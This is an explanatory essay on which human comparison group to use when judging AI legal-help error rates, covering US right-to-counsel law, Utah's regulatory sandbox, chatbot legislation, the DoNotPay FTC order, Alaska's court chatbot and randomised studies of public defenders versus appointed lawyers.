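# Which human baseline to use for AI error rates when the quality of human help depends on wealth

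## Why the choice of comparison group decides the verdict

People who decide whether an AI tool may give legal or medical help usually compare its mistakes with human mistakes. The human performance they choose for that comparison is the baseline. In law the choice is awkward because the help a person gets depends heavily on money. One defendant can have a team of lawyers and investigators while another facing the same criminal charge has a single lawyer with far too many clients. Tenants facing eviction usually have no lawyer.

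The same AI error rate can look good or bad depending on the comparison group, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a serious error, such as a missed deadline or a defence that nobody raises, occurs in 10% of cases when the client has a well-funded lawyer, 25% when the lawyer is overloaded, 60% when there is no lawyer, and 35% when the person relies on an AI tool. In every 100 cases, the tool leads to 25 more serious errors than a well-funded lawyer, 10 more than an overloaded lawyer, and 25 fewer than having no lawyer. A critic could therefore correctly report that the tool makes three and a half times as many serious errors as a good lawyer, while a supporter could correctly report that it removes about 40% of the serious errors people make on their own. Whether the tool does good on balance depends on how many of its users come from each group.

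### Five candidate baselines

People arguing about AI tools use five baselines, and they can easily slip from one to another within a single sentence about "human performance".

The *actual alternative* is the help, if any, that a given user would have had without the AI. It depends on the user rather than on the legal profession, and may be a legal aid lawyer, a cousin who once went to court, or a web search. Hannes Westermann, who built a tool for tenants in Quebec housing disputes, used this baseline when he said in Context's *Legal aid and AI help poor Americans close 'justice gap'* that "the alternative for a lot of people is just having nothing".

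The *average practitioner* baseline is the mean performance of everyone who does the work, including careless and overloaded people. This average can mislead. If well-funded and overloaded lawyers each handled half of all represented cases in the example, the average practitioner would make a serious error in 17.5% of cases, but neither group's clients would face that rate.

The *competent professional* is a practitioner who meets the accepted standard of care. That bar is higher than the average, since the average includes people who fall short of it. The standard depends on what a lawyer ought to do, which can't be determined by counting what lawyers actually do, so the example gives the competent professional no number.

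*Best available help* is what a client with ample money can buy, which is the 10% lawyer in the example. The *entitlement baseline* is the help a person has a right to, in law or as a matter of justice, whether or not they get it. Anyone who uses this baseline has to say which kind of right they mean, because the two can differ. For example, a tenant facing eviction may have no legal right to a lawyer, even though many people think the tenant ought to have one.

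### Who gets which lawyer in the United States

Criminal defendants' legal entitlement to a lawyer goes back to *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963; text and history at FindLaw). Florida charged Gideon with breaking into a poolroom, a felony there. He had no money and asked for a lawyer, but the trial court refused because state law provided one only in death penalty cases. Gideon defended himself "about as well as could be expected of a layman" and lost. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction and held that states must provide a lawyer for criminal defendants who cannot pay, overruling *Betts v. Brady* (1942). Gideon had done fine by the standard of people without lawyers, but the Court thought that was the wrong standard.

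Justice Black's opinion, excerpted in Milestone Documents' *Gideon v. Wainwright*, said that people with money hire "the best lawyers they can get", which Black took as a sign that lawyers in criminal courts are "necessities, not luxuries". His argument starts from the best available help, but the resulting right is to a lawyer, not necessarily the one a rich defendant would choose. A defendant who cannot pay gets either a public defender, who is on salary at a defender's office, or appointed counsel, a private lawyer whom the court assigns and the state or county pays. A defendant with money chooses and pays retained counsel. Researchers have studied empirically how much these lawyers' results differ.

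The right to a state-paid lawyer also doesn't cover every criminal case. An Illinois court convicted Scott of shoplifting goods worth less than $150, an offence that carried up to a year in jail, and fined him $50. In *Scott v. Illinois* (1979, reproduced on Justia), the Supreme Court held that Illinois did not have to pay for a lawyer because Scott received no jail sentence. That rule is still good law, according to *The Embarrassing Sixth Amendment*, a California Law Review article that attacks it. For some poor criminal defendants, then, the entitlement baseline is no lawyer.

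In civil cases that is normal. The Constitution gives no right to a lawyer in civil court, as the Legal Services Corporation, the country's largest funder of civil legal aid, explained in *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans' unmet civil legal needs* (2026). More than half of the 2,096 adults in a July 2024 Harris poll mistakenly thought they had this right in all civil cases, according to the corporation's *More than Half of Americans Mistakenly Think They Have a Right to an Attorney in All Civil Cases*.

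Poor people can get legal aid instead, if there is room. In 2026 a family of four qualified with an annual income of up to $41,250. The organisations that the Legal Services Corporation funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask them for help, so for someone who qualifies and applies, the actual alternative to an AI tool is about an even chance of getting some professional help from them. That alternative also depends on the federal budget. In April 2026 the White House proposed ending the corporation's grants. If Congress did so, every AI tool for poor tenants and debtors would look better against the actual alternative without any change to the tool.

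The best-known figure for unmet need comes from the Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022), which found that people on low incomes got too little legal help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems. The research organisation NORC surveyed about 5,000 adults for the report. The figure covers "substantial" problems, as the legal aid provider PSLS noted in its summary, *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022), and 74% of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in the year. The corporation's *2017 Justice Gap Report* (2017) had put the share of problems without adequate help at 86%. In April 2026 the corporation still cited 92% as its most recent survey result.

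The 92% is a share of problems, not people, and it includes problems for which someone got a little advice as well as those for which they got none. The share for which the actual alternative is no help at all must therefore be lower, but the headline figure does not show by how much.

Court records also show who has a lawyer, though only in disputes that reach court. *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* (National Center for State Courts, 2015) examined 925,344 civil cases, excluding family cases, that ended between July 2012 and June 2013 in ten urban counties. In 76% of them at least one party had no lawyer, usually the defendant. Plaintiffs had lawyers in 92% of cases and defendants in 26%. Many of the cases were debt collection or landlord–tenant disputes, where a lawyer can cost more than the claim is worth. This matters for the choice of baseline because even a defendant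 who could afford a lawyer may sensibly go without one.

These data are old, but no newer national count seems to have replaced them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) still gives the share as roughly three-quarters and cites the 2015 study. Some states have newer figures. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) covers cases filed between July 2025 and June 2026. In the county courts, which mostly hear debt collection cases and also handle evictions, 96% of responding parties had no lawyer, against 17% of the parties who filed. In family cases, about three-quarters of the parties on both sides had no lawyer. The figures omit Denver's county court, and some of these people may still hire a lawyer later. Even so, the comparison group for a Colorado debtor consists almost entirely of people without lawyers,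 while in a divorce the opponent often has no lawyer either.

People without a lawyer may already be using AI. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that self-represented cases rose from a steady 11% or so of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. They also ran an AI-text detector on a sample of federal complaints, and it flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the paper cannot prove that AI caused the rise, and Shah and Levy themselves disclaim a causal estimate. The objection is fair, but whatever caused the rise, some unrepresented people now draft with a general-purpose chatbot. For them, the alternative to a new legal AI tool is an older or cheaper AI tool, and an error rate for unrepresented people from before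 2023 describes a group that has since changed.

### Three things that people call an error rate

Someone who gives a tool's "error rate" may be counting wrong statements, wrong steps in a case, or worse outcomes for the client.

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, gives a good example of why wrong statements should be counted separately from fabricated citations. A person who has lost a federal civil suit against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An AI answers yes and cites the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit. The rule is real and concerns appeal deadlines, but a neighbouring provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer is wrong, and a check for fabricated citations would miss the error. The paper lists eight ways a legal claim can fail, and citing a non-existent source is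 only one of them. Others include relying on law from another jurisdiction or on a rule that a legislature has since amended.

If the person asks on day 10 and files by day 30, the wrong statement has only made them hurry. If they ask on day 40, they will probably conclude that they are too late and take a wrong step by giving up an appeal that was still open to them. Whether that leaves them worse off depends on whether the appeal would have succeeded. If it was hopeless, dropping it may even have saved them money.

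American law makes a similar distinction when it judges lawyers. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), in PolicyRisk's summary, a defendant who complains of an ineffective lawyer must show both that the lawyer's performance was deficient and that, without the errors, there was a reasonable probability of a different result. A claim can therefore fail even when the lawyer made a plain error, because the client would probably have lost anyway. Comparing the rate of successful *Strickland* claims with a count of an AI's errors would understate how often lawyers make mistakes relative to the AI.

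There is some evidence that the quality of a legal document can be a poor guide to how the client fares. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied complaints that people without lawyers had filed in two large categories of federal case, and used features of the prose to flag those that an AI had probably helped to write. Among freely drafted complaints from after the release of ChatGPT, the flagged ones had a median of 6.01 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.40 for the rest. Yet courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended and 53.6% of the unflagged ones. Flagged plaintiffs had no advantage in the rare cases that reached a clear judgment. These figures don't show that AI help hurt these people, because the flag is a proxy, many cases were still pending, and people with weaker claims may be the ones who turn to a chatbot. The citation counts also don't measure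 whether the citations were correct. But someone who had scored only how legal the complaints looked would have expected courts to dismiss a smaller share of the flagged cases.

The error rates being compared must measure the same thing, including the unit they count. Suppose a tool gets 2% of its statements wrong and makes 20 statements in a typical case. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong statement in a case is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Comparing the 2% with a lawyer's errors per case would make the tool look misleadingly good.

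Another problem is that many errors by people without lawyers are failures to respond. A defendant who never answers a debt claim makes no false statement about the law, but this is about the worst thing they can do, because the court can then enter a default judgment. In the National Center for State Courts study, only 7% of defendants in cases that ended this way had a lawyer. Counting only wrong statements would record no errors for a defendant who never answers, so no AI tool could score better.

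Outcomes mislead in another direction, because they have causes that no helper controls. Some debtors lose because they owe the money, and would lose even with the best lawyer in the state. A tool that answers 35% of legal questions wrongly is therefore not shown to be safer by the fact that 60% of unrepresented defendants lose. The four rates in the invented example can be compared only because they all measure the share of cases with at least one serious wrong step. If the 35% had come from a test of the tool's answers to legal questions, it could not be compared with the other three.

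## Matching the comparison group to the decision

None of the five baselines suits every purpose. A regulator deciding whether a company may sell a chatbot to tenants needs a different baseline from a public defender's office considering replacing some of its lawyers with software. Answering three questions is usually enough to choose a baseline: what is the decision, who will use the tool, and what would those people do without it?

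The right baseline depends on the decision because the decision determines what happens if the answer is no. If a regulator refuses to let a company sell the tenant chatbot, tenants go back to whatever they had before, so that is the right baseline. Comparing the chatbot with a competent professional would matter only if refusing it gave tenants competent professionals.

When an office considers replacing its staff with an AI, the alternative is keeping the staff. All its clients already have a human helper, so the displacement share (the fraction of the AI's users who would otherwise have had a human helper) is 100%, and how people manage without a lawyer is irrelevant. The baseline is how well these particular employees perform at their present caseloads. If the clients have a right to a lawyer, though, outperforming the employees isn't enough. Suppose a tool that makes a serious error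 in 24% of cases replaces the overloaded lawyers in the invented example, who make one in 25% of cases. If a 25% error rate fell short of what those clients are legally entitled to, 24% almost certainly does too, and the office still owes them a proper defence.

A court that puts a chatbot on its website is in a different position from a company, because people reasonably take a court's answers as official. The alternatives to the chatbot include the court's own forms, web pages and clerks. A court has little reason to offer a chatbot that does worse than the printed instructions, even if it does better than a person guessing.

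The baseline is easier to choose for advertising, because a seller who says that a tool is as good as a lawyer has already named it. The seller then has to show that the claim is true.

| Decision | Baseline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a company may sell the tool | Actual alternative, worked out separately for each group of users | A refusal leaves people with what they have now |
| Whether a court should adopt it | The court's existing forms and staff, plus a strict limit on errors | People rely on a court's answers as official |
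| Whether to replace staff | The staff's present performance, plus the entitlement baseline where clients have a right to a lawyer | Every user loses a human helper |
| Whether an advertisement is honest | Whichever human the seller mentions | Customers rely on the comparison |

Answering the other two questions requires evidence about people rather than software. A free tool that handles only evictions will probably attract tenants who have no lawyer, while a paid service that reviews contracts competes with lawyers for some of its customers. Even if both tools used the same model and had the same error rate, they could deserve different verdicts.

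### Utah's comparison with what people have now

Utah wrote a comparison with the actual alternative into its rules. Standing Order No. 15, in force from August 2020 and reproduced in committee papers of the Utah Supreme Court (2025), set up a "sandbox", a scheme in which a regulator relaxes its rules for approved businesses and watches the results. Companies with non-lawyer owners could apply, as could services that used non-lawyers or software to do legal work. The court gave the office running the scheme five principles, which were to regulate according to the risk to consumers, judge that risk relative to the legal services now available, set "probabilistic thresholds" for acceptable harm, work from data, and use market incentives.

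The court explained in footnote 15 that, under the second principle, the office should measure risk against consumers' real options rather than "an ideal of perfect legal representation by a lawyer". In many cases, consumers' only real option was no legal help at all. The court had in mind an April 2020 analysis that put unmet legal need at 82% among Utahns with incomes up to twice the poverty line.

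Rejecting perfection as the standard still leaves the average practitioner and the competent professional as possible baselines. The instruction to look at consumers' current options determines the baseline, which therefore differs between consumers. For someone who can pay a lawyer, the baseline is a lawyer. The rule could be criticized for entrenching unequal help, but it correctly identifies what a consumer loses when a regulator blocks an AI tool.

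The thresholds in the third principle combine the probability of a harm with its size. For example, the office might tolerate a 5% chance that a customer overpays by $50 but only a tiny chance that a customer loses a home. The order contains no numbers because the court left them to the office. A business that kept harm below the threshold could leave the sandbox with a licence, and enforcement would generally begin when harm went above it. The court openly accepted that some consumers might be harmed without any enforcement action, though they could still sue.

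The second and third principles can conflict. A service might harm 2% of its users, exceeding a 1% threshold, and still leave its users much better off than they would have been alone. The order has no rule for that case. The choice between comparing a machine with people and setting a fixed maximum has also come up for self-driving vehicles.

### What Utah's harm data can show

By March 2023 the court had authorised 49 businesses, which had provided over 40,000 services to 24,000 customers. The office linked seven of the 14 complaints to potential harm from a legal service. The court called the results promising in a letter to the state bar.

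*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) extends the count to January 2024. By then there had been 76,216 services and nine complaints about the three harms that the office tracked: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to exercise legal rights, and the purchase of something unnecessary or inappropriate. That is one such complaint for every 8,468 services. The total for complaints of all kinds is less reliable, because the paper gives it as 14 but also gives a rate of one in 4,011 services, which implies 19. The office had also commissioned three audits of case files, which found no substantial harm and at least satisfactory work.

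These complaint rates are low, but many harmed customers may not complain. Someone who gives up an appeal because of a wrong deadline, as in the earlier example, has lost a legal right and may never find out. Nobody knows what share of harmed customers complain. If one in ten did, nine complaints would mean harm in about 0.12% of services, and if one in a hundred did, it would be about 1.2%.

They also can't be compared with traditional legal services because, as Cornett and colleagues point out, nobody systematically tracks equivalent data on those services. A working group that advises the Utah Supreme Court (2026) similarly wrote in a draft report dated 26 August 2026 that complaints to a hotline about a few businesses are not readily comparable with bar complaints or malpractice suits against thousands of lawyers. So Utah adopted a relative rule but never had the human error rates needed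 to apply it. Limited staffing probably contributed, since two full-time employees and a volunteer board did most of the work of running the scheme.

The data are even less informative about AI. Lawyers and their staff, in some cases with form-filling software, delivered about four-fifths of the services. Only one business got permission to work without regular lawyer involvement, and it withdrew before launching. All three companies with software-based services had some involvement from lawyers. The Utah results are therefore mostly evidence about lawyers who work for unusual companies, rather than about the safety of AI legal help. The evaluators work for IAALS, the research institute that developed the model on which Utah largely built its sandbox, so their favourable reading deserves a little caution.

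In the same 2023 letter, the court partly returned to lawyers as the standard. It assumed that licensed lawyers are competent and classed services as riskier the less a lawyer took part. The court kept its relative rule, but a lawyer-free service would have to satisfy two independent lawyers before it opened, and so before anyone could find out whether it was better than no help.

Another change in the letter fits the original baseline well. From July 2023, new applicants had to show that they would reach consumers whom the market underserved. If they succeed, fewer of their users would otherwise have had a lawyer, so a comparison with little or no help becomes more accurate.

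The sandbox is still running, now in its second phase inside the state bar, and is authorized until August 2027, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*. The working group thinks the sandbox came too early, because capable AI arrived about five years later and its makers released it directly to consumers without asking Utah for permission. The group doesn't recommend keeping the sandbox open just to wait for an autonomous AI lawyer. It proposes letting legal software operate outside the normal licensing rules if it carries certain warnings.

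### Rules that take the licensed lawyer as the standard

American states restrict the "unauthorised practice of law", which roughly means giving legal help to someone else without a licence. Utah's rule, for example, covers advice and drafting that apply the law to another person's "facts and circumstances". Under these rules, a licence serves as a proxy for competence, so no one has to measure how often licensed lawyers or unlicensed helpers make mistakes.

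Representing yourself isn't practising law, because you aren't acting for anyone else. A tenant may therefore write her own answer to an eviction claim, however hopeless, while a company whose software tells her what to write risks breaking the law. This makes sense if a tenant who can't use the software goes to a lawyer instead. If she writes the answer alone, blocking the software raises the error rate from 35% to 60% in the invented example.

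Authorities seldom enforce these rules. The Utah working group gives the example of tax software, which applies the law to a customer's facts and fills in a form. That would count as practising law in some places, yet no one proposes to shut it down. The group also cites research finding that lawyers report unlicensed practice more often than consumers do, which suggests that protecting consumers isn't the only motive.

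Chatbots have put pressure on this arrangement. State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), though many have nothing to do with law. New York's Senate Bill S7263 would use the licensed professional as the standard. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the bill would bar a chatbot's owner from letting it give substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Users could sue for actual damages, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence.

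StateScoop reported that a Senate committee approved the bill 6–0. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists it as pending in the Senate Rules Committee, where it moved on 5 June 2026. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill is vague and reaches far beyond chatbots that pretend to be lawyers.

The bill is an example of a rule that ignores what users would otherwise do. Sateesh Nori, who works on access to legal services in New York, told the Utah group in May 2026 that the bill could force his organisation to shut down two tools, one for tenants with poor housing conditions and another for people trying to recover a security deposit. Few people would hire a lawyer over a deposit. What the user would otherwise have done might still matter in court, because a user who claims actual damages would presumably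 have to show that the advice left them worse off than they would have been without it.

Some states are more permissive. Under a Texas statute, software isn't practising law if it clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Utah's draft rule would require a few more warnings, including that the tool can make mistakes and that conversations with it are not confidential. The group drafting it has not yet decided whether to require a human lawyer's involvement too. Colorado has a three-year policy of not prosecuting providers who meet certain conditions, including disclosure and either supervision by a lawyer or another form of quality control. The policy excludes matters that involve incarceration, juvenile detention, safety or custodial decisions. These exclusions are sensible because errors in such matters can do great harm and some of the people involved have a right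 to a lawyer.

A rule that requires only a warning avoids the choice of baseline. A warning that a tool can make mistakes is equally true whether the tool errs in 1% of cases or 60%. Warnings may be a reasonable condition for sale, but no one can tell from them whether the tool is better than what its users have now.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a federal case in Illinois, further complicates the comparison. The insurer says that a woman settled a disability claim in January 2024, and that a year later her lawyer told her the release she had signed prevented her from reopening it. The complaint, excerpted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, alleges that she then used ChatGPT to attack the settlement and filed 21 motions. When the court turned her down, she allegedly used it to start another lawsuit. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing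 that people who misuse the chatbot are responsible, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The case was still pending on 9 October, when Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) described it as among the first to test whether AI-assisted briefs are unlicensed practice.

If the insurer's account is right, this user's alternative to ChatGPT was a lawyer who had already given her the correct answer. Comparing ChatGPT with having no help would therefore be wrong in her case, however common that comparison is for other users. It was also her opponent who went to court over the alleged harm, and a baseline built only around users would leave out the opponent's costs.

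### When the seller chooses the baseline

DoNotPay sold an online legal service to subscribers. The Federal Trade Commission's *Decision and Order*, issued on 14 January 2025, settled a false advertising case against the company. The commission alleged that DoNotPay lacked sufficient evidence for its claims that its service operated like a human lawyer when it wrote demand letters and started cases in small claims court. The company neither admitted nor denied this, but agreed to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

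DoNotPay may not make such claims unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. That means tests, studies or similar work that qualified people carried out objectively, using methods the profession accepts. The same condition applies to claims that the service performs like a professional in any other field, such as accounting or medicine.

Customers who read that a service works like a lawyer are deciding whether they still need one, so the relevant baseline is a lawyer. That would be true even if most DoNotPay customers could not afford one. Their lack of money might be a good argument for letting the company sell its service, which the order doesn't prevent. The order doesn't specify how good the lawyer must be, but customers would presumably imagine a competent one, so a test against the most overloaded lawyers in the county would be poor support for the claim.

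The order also forbids DoNotPay from misrepresenting that its service will save customers legal fees. A company can save people legal fees only if they would otherwise have paid them, so a company that advertises such savings implies that some of its users would have hired a lawyer. It can't consistently tell a regulator that all of them would have had no help.

### A court chatbot with no room for error

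Alaska's courts set a much stricter standard for their own chatbot. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* describes a chatbot that explains probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. According to TechStory, Stacey Marz, the courts' administrative director, said that "we need to be 100% accurate" and that this was very hard with the technology. Officials had expected the work to take three months, but it took more than a year. In *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, Perlo (2026) blamed the delays on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and other unexpected results.

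The developers tested AVA on 91 questions about probate. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that AVA inferred incorrect legal principles in early tests, so the developers restricted it to reference material they had checked in advance. The courts released it in January 2026, according to Court Leader (2026).

Marz's target of zero errors is an absolute standard, meaning that it applies however often humans err. A court has good reasons to be this strict, because a grieving relative is likely to trust the court's own website and can already fall back on its forms and instructions. But no test of 91 questions could show that a chatbot meets the target. A chatbot that got 1% of such questions wrong would still have about a 40% chance of answering all 91 correctly, if its errors were independent.

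A zero-error target can also harm the people a chatbot is meant to help. While the developers worked on AVA, people settling estates used the help already available. If an imperfect chatbot would have helped them make fewer mistakes, the delay left them worse off. To find out, the court would need an error rate for people who use only its forms, but a 100% target gives no one a reason to measure it.

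Beagle+ is a legal information chatbot in British Columbia. According to a companion article from the Cyberjustice Laboratory, its developers raised its accuracy from 70% to 90%, partly by moving to a newer model, and had legal experts review more than 5,300 of its conversations. A tool that is 90% accurate would fail Marz's test badly, but it could still be much better than what many of its users would have found on their own.

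### Common mistakes

If the baseline is chosen after the results are out, a company can look for humans who do worse than its tool, and its critics can look for humans who do better. A regulator can prevent this by writing down the comparison before anyone runs the test, in enough detail to leave no choice later. For example, it could specify tenants without lawyers in one county's eviction court, judged by the share of cases with at least one serious wrong step. Harm thresholds are also better set in advance, because an office that sees the complaint figures before deciding how many complaints are acceptable will be tempted to choose a number that existing businesses already meet.

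Another mistake is to use one baseline for very different users. Suppose that in the invented example half of the tool's users would otherwise have had a well-funded lawyer, with a 10% rate of serious error, and the other half no lawyer, with a 60% rate. The tool's 35% rate would harm the first half and help the second, but comparing it with the average baseline, also 35%, would show no difference. Utah's sandbox had a similar mix of users. By March 2023, small business services made up 40% of its work, military benefits 21% and immigration 13%. A company that wants a contract reviewed can often pay a lawyer, while many people with immigration problems can't, so an average across the two groups wouldn't be an accurate baseline for either.

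People who defend AI tools also tend to assume that users would otherwise have no help, even when free help exists. In Utah, community justice advocates give free legal advice. They are non-lawyers trained in areas such as housing, debt and protective orders. An interim report to the Utah Supreme Court in February 2026 shows that the sandbox admitted several community justice advocate programmes. A company that applies today to sell an AI tool to Utah tenants should therefore expect a somewhat stronger comparison group than in 2020.

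How much stronger it is depends on how many tenants the advocates reach. In a survey for the same report, 92% of the judges and commissioners who responded had never encountered one of these advocates. Free help that hardly anyone gets is also a poor baseline. It is better to ask people who sign up for the tool what they would do without it, and to ask local legal aid offices and advocates how many such cases they turn away.

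## How well criminal defendants are represented

The invented example gave well-funded lawyers a 10% rate of serious error and overloaded lawyers 25%. Judging a real AI tool for criminal defence would require real figures. Court records are the obvious source, since they usually show what kind of lawyer each defendant had and how the case ended, but a simple comparison of those outcomes can be badly misleading.

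Suppose two equally good lawyers each defend 100 people. With either lawyer, courts convict 90% of defendants when the evidence is strong and 30% when it is weak. If the evidence is strong against 80 of the first lawyer's clients and 20 of the second's, courts will convict 78 of the first lawyer's clients and 42 of the second's. The 36-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the strength of the evidence against their clients.

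This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when people with different cases end up with different kinds of lawyer. It is hard to avoid because clients and lawyers usually choose each other. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, point out that a weaker lawyer from a famous law school could have the better record just by attracting defendants who were more likely to win. Iyengar (2007), in *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel*, reports that federal defendants who hired their own lawyers were slightly older, more often married and much less likely to belong to a minority. Many were charged with financial crimes, while drug defendants more often had government-paid lawyers.

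Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but the records rarely show whether the main witness was believable. Assigning lawyers at random deals with this problem, because both groups of defendants should then have about the same mix of strong and weak cases, including in ways that nobody wrote down. Any difference in results that is too big to be luck must therefore come from the assignment.

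### Murder cases in Philadelphia

Since April 1993, Philadelphia has assigned lawyers almost at random to murder defendants who can't afford one. A court clerk logged these defendants and assigned every fifth one to the Defender Association, the city's public defender. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, compared the results for cases from 1994 to 2005.

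The clerk had assigned 480 of the 3,157 defendants in their sample to the public defender. These defendants were similar to the others in age and criminal record. The main difference was that 77% of them faced a weapons charge, compared with 83% of the others.

Many defendants didn't keep the type of lawyer they were first assigned. The Defender Association had to give up a case if, for example, it had previously represented an important witness, and it took replacement cases from the other group. Some defendants found the money to hire a lawyer. By the formal arraignment, a hearing early in the case, 59.2% of the defendants assigned to the public defender had one, as did 15.5% of the rest. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would therefore have reintroduced the selection effect.

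Anderson and Heaton instead used the clerk's original assignment as an instrumental variable. This is something that changes which treatment people get, here the type of lawyer, but has no other connection with the result. The simplest version of the calculation is:

effect of having a public defender = difference in outcomes between the two assigned groups ÷ difference in the share who had a public defender

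Courts imposed life sentences on 26.2% of the defendants first assigned to appointed counsel and 19.5% of those first assigned to the public defender, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. But assignment to the public defender raised the share of defendants represented by one by only 43.7 points. Dividing 6.7 by 0.437 gives an effect of about 15 points. This estimate applies only to defendants whose type of lawyer depended on the clerk's rotation, not to those who would have switched anyway.

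The researchers' preferred version also adjusts for the defendants' characteristics, charges and criminal records. It shows that having a public defender:

- lowered the chance of a murder conviction by 11 points, or 19%
- lowered the chance of a life sentence by 16 points, or 62%
- shortened the expected time in prison by 2.6 years, or 24%

The life sentence result is the most reliable because it holds in every version of the analysis, including one that compares defendants in the same case. The murder conviction result is much less reliable. Without adjustments, the reduction is only 5 points, which could easily be chance. The adjusted reduction of 11 points is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and it is no longer significant after the researchers correct for having tested many outcomes. The estimated reduction in prison time shrinks to about nine months when defendants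 in the same case are compared, although that estimate is very imprecise.

Public defenders made no clear difference to whether a client was convicted of any charge, as about 80% of both groups were. Death sentences were too rare for the study to detect an effect. But public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty. Anderson and Heaton think public defenders persuaded more clients to accept a deal on a lesser charge, which spared them a murder conviction and a life sentence. A researcher who counted every guilty result as a failure by the lawyer would have concluded that the two kinds of lawyer were about equally good.

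Anderson and Heaton also analysed the same data with ordinary regression, the method used in most earlier studies. It adjusts for recorded differences but does not use the random assignment. With this method, the estimated reduction in life sentences fell from 16 percentage points to 5, the estimated reduction in prison time fell from 2.6 years to 0.7, and the reduction in murder convictions disappeared.

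### Why the public defenders did better

To find out why the results differed, Anderson and Heaton interviewed 20 judges and lawyers. Money seems to explain much of the difference. An appointed lawyer got a flat $2,000 to prepare for a murder trial, or $1,333 if the case ended without one, and up to $400 for each day in court. Lawyers therefore earned more for a longer trial but not for extra preparation. If two appointed lawyers had worked the hours typical of a federal death penalty trial, they would have made just over $2 an hour. Many respected lawyers refused the work, and some who accepted it took on far more cases than they could prepare.

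Appointed lawyers also needed a judge's permission to pay for an investigator or an expert, and judges sometimes refused. Judges also chose the lawyers, so a lawyer who asked for too much might worry about not being appointed again. The Defender Association had its own budget for experts. It put two salaried lawyers on each of its murder cases, helped by investigators and by specialists who searched the client's background for reasons for a lighter sentence.

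Most appointed lawyers worked alone, so they were less likely to have a colleague tell them their theory of the case was weak. Some denied being isolated and said they discussed cases with other lawyers at the courthouse. One thought time with the client was "highly overrated".

These explanations are plausible, but random assignment can't separate their effects. It shows that the defence as a whole was better, but not how much better an appointed lawyer would have done with, say, an investigator. Anderson had worked for the Defender Association from 1996 to 2004, which is a reason for some caution about the interviews, though his views are unlikely to have affected the clerk's rotation.

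### Smaller differences in other courts

Philadelphia's fees were notoriously low, so its results may not apply elsewhere. In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov (2022) studied San Francisco, where the public defender's office avoids representing more than one person accused of the same crime because their interests may conflict. One usually gets a public defender and the others get private lawyers paid by the court. Shem-Tov compared 7,164 defendants in cases that had both kinds of lawyer.

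The public defender on duty chose one of the defendants rather than drawing one at random, and had about an hour to read the police reports, talk to the defendants and decide. Shem-Tov found that the choice was unrelated to the defendants' race, age, criminal record or the severity of the charges, and argues that it was as good as random. But the public defender may have learned things from those conversations that were not in the court's database and that affected the choice.

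Iyengar compared public defenders in federal courts with private lawyers from an approved panel, whom the government paid by the hour. The courts were supposed to assign cases randomly, so Iyengar tested whether defendants' characteristics predicted their type of lawyer and dropped the districts and years where they did. This left about 45,000 cases from 1997 to 2001. Panel lawyers were over 8 percentage points less likely than public defenders to negotiate a guilty plea to a lesser charge.

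In a 2019 version of the San Francisco paper, Shem-Tov argued that this screening doesn't reliably find the courts that assign cases randomly. Shem-Tov's own federal analysis compared defendants in the same case and adjusted for their order on the indictment, which was related to how culpable they were. Shem-Tov found a much smaller advantage for public defenders.

| Cases | Convictions with a public defender | Prison with a public defender |
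|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia murder cases (Anderson and Heaton) | 19% fewer for murder, no clear change for any charge | 62% lower chance of a life sentence, 24% less expected time |
| San Francisco co-defendants (Shem-Tov) | 6.4% fewer | 22% lower chance of prison, 10% shorter terms |
| Federal cases (Iyengar) | 0.3 points fewer | 5 to 8 months shorter sentences, depending on the calculation |
| Federal co-defendants (Shem-Tov) | No change | 1% lower chance of prison, about 5% shorter terms |

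All four comparisons favour public defenders, but by very different amounts. One likely reason is that San Francisco's appointed private lawyers have to meet strict competence requirements, and state guidelines call for paying them about as much as comparable public defenders. Another is that a murder charge leaves more room for a lawyer to affect the sentence. The Philadelphia figures alone therefore can't be used to estimate how much worse appointed counsel are in another city.

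No rule of thumb can correct the older, non-random studies, because their bias can run in either direction. Ordinary regression made the public defenders' advantage look too small in Philadelphia and too large in San Francisco. In San Francisco, public defenders' clients had prison terms 36% shorter in the raw comparison and 18% shorter after adjustment, but only 11% shorter when Shem-Tov compared defendants in the same case.

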